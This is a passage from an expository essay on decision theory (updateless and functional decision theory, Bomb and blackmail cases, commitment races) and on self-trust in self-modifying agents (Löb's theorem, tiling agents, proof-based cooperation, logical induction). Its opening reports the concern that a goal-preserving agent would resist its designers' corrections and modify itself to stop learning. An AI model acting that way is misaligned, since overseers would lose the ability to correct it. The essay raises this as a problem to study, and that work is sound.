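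Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic agent's tendency to preserve its goals can be a problem. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more, it would want to modify itself to stop learning.

### Choosing a policy or a function

The idea behind updateless choice is that if an agent would have wanted to bind herself to an act, perhaps she should perform it whether or not she did. The agent considers every policy, meaning every way of matching acts to observations. She picks the policy that was best before she made her observations, then does what it prescribes for what she has observed. The hitchhiker at the cash machine still compares 989,010 with 10,000, and he pays. Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009, and Soares and Fallenstein note that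 it resembles the ideas of Gauthier and Meacham.

Being updateless doesn't help an agent who already has a copy if she still thinks she can't influence the copy's choice. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in the paper of that name, adds the idea that an agent's choice is the output of a decision procedure, which may also be at work in a copy of her or in a predictor's model of her. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, wherever they are. An agent who imagines herself defecting should likewise imagine her copy defecting. She then compares the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect, and cooperates.

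Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation like this. In the smoking case, whatever causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so a smoker's decision makes no difference to it. The theory therefore recommends smoking in this case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The usual forms of causal and evidential decision theory each recommend only one of these choices.

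MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two ideas formally. In the table below, U is utility, D is the agent's act, R is her rule for choosing it, and O is what she has observed. The expression do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes.

| Theory | What the agent maximises |
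|---|---|
| Evidential | The expected value of U, given D and O |
| Causal | The expected value of U, given do(D) and O |
| Functional | The expected value of U, given do(R) |

The functional agent leaves out O, which makes her updateless, and she imagines changing her rule instead of her act. These two features are enough for her to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an updateless causal decision theorist would also leave it. When an agent plays against a copy of herself, it also matters whether changing her rule would change the copy's. It wouldn't if causation is physical, as ordinarily understood, but it would if causation is logical, as functional theorists understand it.

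Nobody has fully worked out this logical understanding. A decision function gives its output necessarily, so the agent has to imagine a mathematical impossibility to evaluate any other choice. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function gave a different output, the opaque box could be empty, hold a million, or hold a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison has some force, since a deliberating agent doesn't yet know her function's output either, but it doesn't provide a method for working out what else would be different.

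Will MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours shows one. The two machines are running different algorithms if the sign means the same in both places, but the same algorithm if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which description is right, or whether a predictor has run the agent's own algorithm. Many predictors wouldn't need to run it anyway. If Scots tended to take one box and the English both, a predictor could do fairly well just by knowing where people came from. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the usual argument for taking one is just as strong.

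### The bomb and the blackmailer

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

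Functional decision theory recommends Left. If the woman's decision procedure led her to take Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and she would have found no bomb and saved $100. As a policy, taking Right costs $100 every time, whereas taking Left kills her with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. But she can see the bomb, so she knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100. MacAskill argues that any acceptable theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings her most.

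Defenders of the theory compare her to a gambler who has lost a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds. The bet was still a good one, and complaining about it afterwards doesn't show that it was a bad one. The comparison is flawed because the gambler's stake is already gone, while this woman can still walk away for $100. By doing so, she loses only her conformity to a policy that would have been good for her in other circumstances. The case resembles Parfit's second coconut case, in which a useful disposition required him to die just as a rescue party arrived.

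Schwarz makes the same point with a case in which the blackmailer has less at stake. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became known, and a single payment of $1 would keep it secret. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse to pay, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz replies that this man is already facing blackmail and can't choose not to be. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

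In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable existence to none. If he follows functional decision theory, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a follower of causal decision theory has none and is better off. A functional theorist can reply that the case is rigged, because the father follows functional decision theory whatever theory his son follows. If fathers always reasoned as their sons do, few sons who choose to have no children would exist.

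These cases reflect a dispute over what it means for a theory to do well. Functional theorists point out that people who follow their theory end up with more money in Newcomb's problem and more often survive the desert. Critics usually reply that such problems reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some imaginary problems do this, such as one in which a predictor enriches everyone who chooses the option that comes first alphabetically. They think Newcomb's problem is different, because its predictor rewards people for what they will do, regardless of how they decide.

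In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but now a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new problem, since taking just one gains them nothing. Suppose the predictions in both problems are correct.

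| Disposition in the original problem | Gain in Newcomb's problem | Gain in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who faces each problem once gains $1,000 more by being disposed to take both boxes. Which disposition earns more overall depends on which problem is more common. A reader of the post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems true of ordinary life, and it is a good reason to be trustworthy. But if the case for functional decision theory rests on how common various problems are, it supports having a useful disposition, and Parfit had already denied that a useful disposition makes the resulting acts rational.

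Schwarz also resists inferring what a rational agent would choose from what she would bind herself to do. He is willing to suppose that an ideally rational agent who knew about Newcomb's problem in advance would bind herself to take one box. When she reached the boxes, she would carry out her earlier plan like an automaton, without deciding to take one box. Her case is then no more helpful than Gauthier's example of the person tied to a couch with a tube in her mouth.

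To design a successful agent, Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. A man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse, and prisoners who care about each other have an ordinary reason to cooperate. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. His approach explains much real behaviour, but under it a purely selfish hitchhiker would still keep the money when he reached the cash machine.

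### Committing before one knows enough

Agents who bind themselves early can also harm one another. Suppose two people each demand a share of $10. If the demands add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If one person visibly commits to demanding $9 before the other has decided, the other can get at most $1. Each therefore has a reason to commit before finding out what the other is doing. This is sometimes called a commitment race.

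Suppose two people get $5 each if neither commits. If only one commits, that person gets $9 and the other accepts $1. If both commit, they get nothing. If q is the probability that the other person commits, committing is worth 9 × (1 − q) and waiting is worth 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q), so committing is better whenever q is below 0.8. If each commits with probability 0.8, neither can do better by changing. Each then expects to gain $1.80, instead of the $5 they would get if neither committed, and 64% of the time both get nothing.

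Updateless choice can make the conflict worse. An ordinary agent who learns that his rival has already demanded $9 will accept the remaining $1. An updateless agent may refuse it, because a policy of refusing would have discouraged the demand. But his rival may be updateless too, and may have demanded $9 because that seemed the best policy before she knew anything about him. Neither gives way, and each is acting on a judgement made when they knew least about the other. They could wait for more information before fixing their policies, but then a rival who didn't wait could exploit them.

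### Treating these theories as theories of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a post on the online forum where many of these ideas developed, proposes a compromise that divides the subject in two. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should bind their later selves, even to choices that will then be irrational. The post invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes it pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, as functional decision theory recommends, but she doesn't have to believe that her choice affects the past or that paying is rational once she is safe.

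This is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. It also makes the Bomb case less baffling, because a woman who takes the Left box needn't be confused about what will happen. She is being loyal to her past self, even though it will kill her. The post concedes that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment with her life at stake. A person who expects to break it in such a case faces the same difficulty as the person with the vial, and has probably not made the whole commitment.

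Wei Dai objected in the discussion that the post's author gives up the word "rational" too soon. Before giving it up, he would like to rule out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational. Gauthier hoped for such an account. The author doesn't regard the truce as the final answer either, and expects the dispute to return to metaphysical questions about what a choice can determine.

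The post calls the great commitment tautologically good because nobody could object to doing what it would have been good to commit to. But what that is depends on when the agent would have made the commitment and what she knew then. For example, committing to demand $9 is excellent against someone who hasn't committed to anything, but ruinous if the other person has already made the same commitment. One reader asked whether they had just committed themselves to saying $9 in every such game.

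## Can an agent reason soundly about its own future decisions?

A planner relies on decisions she has not yet made. Someone who makes the great commitment, for example, has to expect her later self to work out correctly what it would have been good to commit to. Logicians and computer scientists study this kind of self-trust through programs that act only on what they can prove. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one such program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), it can rewrite any part of its own code once it proves that the change is worthwhile.

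Such a program has to reason about proofs that its rewritten version will find. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the program can conclude about those proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code each proof in it as a number, so the system can express statements about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "P has a proof in this system". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem as follows:

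If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P" (□P → P), it also proves P. The system can therefore prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it proves P anyway, though we might expect a good system to prove this for every P.

The standard proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose the system proves □P → P.

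1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives P, so P is provable too.
2. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then P.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. The system can verify that it has proved L, and P follows from L.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

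Nothing determines whether the Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", is true. But Löb's theorem also shows that a related sentence, "this sentence is provable", is both provable and true. The system can easily prove that if the sentence is provable, then it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the system can prove the sentence itself.

### Trusting a successor

People often trust a reasoner whose choices they can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe its moves would aim at winning. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning, especially about systems like oneself, including one's future self. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces work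 by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent that improves itself could reason this way reliably.

Suppose an agent performs an act only if it has proved that the act is safe. It could hand over its work to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. To approve the successor without predicting each of its acts, the agent might argue:

1. The successor will perform an act only if it has proved that the act is safe.
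2. If the system proves that an act is safe, then the act is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's code. The second premise is □P → P, where P is "this act is safe", and the agent needs it for every act the successor might perform. By Löb's theorem, it can prove the premise for an act only if the system already proves that the act is safe. Suppose one possible act is flooding a city, and the system proves that this is unsafe. If the system also proved the second premise for this act, it would prove that the act is safe, and would be inconsistent. An agent with a consistent system therefore can't approve the successor by this argument.

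Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" (2013). It arises even for an agent that never rewrites itself, because its future self is also a successor. The agent could examine each of its future actions individually, but then it would have to do all of its future reasoning in advance.

A stronger system can supply the missing premise. Let S₀ be the original system. S₁ is S₀ with the added assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, S₂ adds the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₂ can approve a successor that uses S₁, and that successor can approve one that uses S₀. The agent that uses S₀ has no weaker system in the series to give to a successor. An agent that starts with S₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors, but each generation can prove less than the one before, even though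 the work doesn't require successors to be weaker.

### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each approves a successor of the same kind. In one of their constructions, every generation uses the same axioms, which refer to a number κ of unspecified size. If the successor proves a statement about κ, the agent can still infer only the same statement about κ − 1, which is slightly weaker. This is enough for an agent that needs its successor's actions to be safe until κ steps have passed in total, because one of those steps passes before the successor takes over.

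An agent that trusted its later proofs completely could postpone an action forever. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent wants to press a button but doesn't mind on which day. It waits whenever it can prove that it will press the button later. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it on a later day. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that it will press the button in either case, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Soares and Fallenstein note the similarity to Satan's apple, but here the agent has also proved a false statement, that it will press the button.

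In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 forum post, the agent proves that safety proofs will exist when the successor acts, rather than that the successor's acts will be safe. The first premise of the argument above already establishes this, so the agent doesn't need the second. Somebody who trusts the system can then infer that the acts will be safe. Payor expects the method to be brittle. The agent must also accept a weaker standard than safety without being able to prove that this standard is good enough.

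*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The system therefore does not need to prove its own reliability, but there is still some risk that the successor will fail.

Löb's theorem is about trusting proofs in general, while *The Self-Improvement Problem* is about verifying particular rewrites. The paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own code. A simple argument of this kind supposes that some test correctly judges whether any proposed rewrite would be an improvement. A programmer could then create a rewrite that runs the test on itself, behaves badly if the test approves it, and behaves well if the test rejects it. The test would be wrong either way, so no such test exists. An agent can still accept only the rewrites it can verify, but it will miss some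 improvements.

### The five-and-ten problem

To choose well, an agent also has to consider acts that it won't perform. Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is hard for a deterministic program, which will take only one of its options. If the program knows its own code well enough, it assigns the other options probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

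Adding a little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. In one example, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Given that it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot for a reset. If the agent counts this against the best option, it may reject the option because of damage that choosing it wouldn't cause.

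An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can make a stranger mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, it may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Suppose it searches for a proof of the following sentence, F:

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. This looks like a cautious rule, because the agent gives up the larger note only if it has proof that the smaller one is better. But it takes the $5, for the following reason:

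1. Suppose F is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5.
2. It will get $5, so the first half of F is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if F is provable, F is true. The system can prove this by analysing the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves F. The agent finds the proof, provided it searches far enough, and takes the $5.

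The agent has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is true in the logician's sense of "if", but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent needed to know what it *would* get by taking the $10, which the logician's "if" doesn't express.

In one proposed remedy, called "playing chicken with the universe", the agent starts by looking for a proof that it won't take one of its options. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option at once, without comparing it to the others. A system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make the conclusion false by taking the option. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove that the larger note is worth $10. A proof that taking it would bring nothing therefore leads quickly to a proof that the agent won't take it, which the remedy rules out.

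Under this remedy, an agent must be unable to prove what it will choose before it chooses. This resembles the weak version of Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, but here the programmer has to enforce this inability. The remedy blocks the bad proof but doesn't explain what makes a claim about an untaken option correct, an explanation that functional decision theory also needs.

### Cooperation by proof

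The same form of reasoning can help programs cooperate. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of an agent and its copy, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 3.

The simplest way to secure cooperation is to use a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But it would defect against a program that differed only in the spacing of its code. FairBot instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. They could both cooperate, or they could both fail to find a proof and defect, so the rule seems to have two solutions, like "do X if and only if I intend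 X".

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proved in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014) that two FairBots cooperate. In Levine's argument, P is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The proof system can derive this implication, □P → P, from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P, so both FairBots cooperate.

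FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only truths. A player whose opponent submits FairBot therefore can't get 3, but she can get 2, the best available score, by submitting FairBot herself. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets its owner only 2, when she could have got 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which defects against such a program but cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

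These results show which program it is good to submit. They don't establish that cooperating is rational at the moment of acting, because FairBot's code doesn't use the payoffs. Its owner considers them when she submits the program, and she is then committed to its move.

#### Limits on the length of proofs

A real program can't search forever. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Two copies of a FairBot that searches only for proofs within a length limit cooperate once the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large it must be as an open problem.

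In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled, for the proof system they use, the related question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit on proof length. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof within that limit that the other program will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect.

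Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length. So either both programs find the proofs they are looking for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but then DupocBot would have proved something false. So neither finds a proof, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

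The same exchange shows what happens when two CupodBots meet. Because two DupocBots cooperate when the limit is large enough, two CupodBots defect.

| Programs that meet | Result when the limit is large enough |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect |

The generous rule does badly in both of its matches. Two CupodBots defect for the same reason two FairBots cooperate. Each bot finds a proof that would not exist if the bots didn't act on it. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

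#### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Payor found another way for programs to cooperate, based on the idea that a program should cooperate when it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it did. In one formal version, each program cooperates if it can prove □B → B, where B is "both programs cooperate".

1. If B is provable, then "if □B, then B" is provable as well, because it follows trivially from B.
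2. If "if □B, then B" is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so B is true.
3. Together, these steps show that if B is provable, then B. This is the statement that the programs are searching for.
4. They find the proof and cooperate.

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this argument doesn't need a specially constructed sentence that refers to itself.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what the simulation does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must sometimes act without running a simulation. If each does this with probability 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 1/0.05 = 20 levels on average. If the programs always cooperate when they act without simulating, both end up cooperating. Levine reports that supporters consider this approach more robust than the one based on Löb's theorem.

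All these methods depend on what information each program has about the other. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes. If both can always do this, the only stable outcomes, when neither player randomises, are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. Parfit's hitchhiker likewise depends on the driver being able to tell whether he will pay.

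### Trusting one's later beliefs

A program that acts only on proofs has no basis for choosing when it hasn't found one. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' "Logical Induction" (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Levine explains it as a market in which each statement is a stock and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to it. More theorems become known each day. The prices must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

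Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later credences. Suppose φ is "the trillionth digit of π is 7", and the reasoner's credence in it today is 0.1. It expects to know more next month. Roughly, the result is that

credence today in φ, given that next month's credence in φ will be above p, is at least p,

apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time. If p is 0.9, the reasoner now treats a future credence above 0.9 as making φ at least about 90% likely, although it can't yet do the calculations that would produce that credence.

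A trader could make money from a reasoner that persistently lacked this trust. Suppose the reasoner valued stocks like φ at only 0.6 today, conditional on their price being above 0.9 next month. The trader could buy them today on that condition and sell them next month for at least 0.3 more. If this kept happening, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the definition rules out.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the reasoner doesn't have to be certain that its later beliefs are true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But the self-trust result guarantees little about any particular day, since the error only has to shrink eventually. The result is also about beliefs, not decisions, so the diner could trust everything she will believe after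 her first glass and still expect to order a second.

### Trusting one's later decisions

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later decision if it doesn't prefer to change that decision when it can. They study agents that use updateless choice and keep the same utility function throughout. They assume a fair environment, meaning one that rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it decides.

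If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, it never has a reason to rewrite itself. For any policy that involves rewriting, some policy without it leads to the same outward behaviour and, in a fair environment, is worth just as much. This result is easy to prove but shows little about trust, because a single calculation has already settled every later act.

Trust matters more for an agent that chooses its response to each situation separately, and such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If q is its credence that the other press is green, the expected value in dollars is 10q for green and 5(1 − q) for red, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. It would gain by rewriting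 itself to press green both times.

Demski and colleagues therefore add assumptions that exclude such traps, and prove that the agent then never strictly prefers a rewrite, even though it doesn't know which act it will later choose. Suppose a rewrite would force a particular act tomorrow. In a fair environment, forcing the act is worth no more than choosing it freely. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best combination of an act today and an act tomorrow. If the agent expects to choose its part of that combination tomorrow, it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

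The expectation is strong because, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, as if a chess player could state the value of her next move before finding it. The theorem also covers only rewrites that are certain to work and that change the response to a single situation. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), which instead gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that the original proof tolerates mistakes about how good the later choice will be. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, no rewrite can look more than ε better than leaving itself alone.

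Demski and colleagues want to prove a similar theorem for an agent based on logical induction. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so the agent would be unwise to follow whatever policy looked best before it had done any thinking. They use a variant of counterfactual mugging to illustrate how they want the agent to choose instead. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have given her the $10 after heads. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays.

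In the variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the coin lands tails, the predictor may consider only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses. In that case, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair. So the updateless agent uses what it has learned except where the predictor's reasoning gives it a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way. They replace the observation with the agent's full set of beliefs at the time, to which the agent can assign probabilities using a version of logical induction devised by Sam Eisenstat. They conjecture that a few further conditions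 on the agent's beliefs would be enough for a theorem, but haven't proved it.
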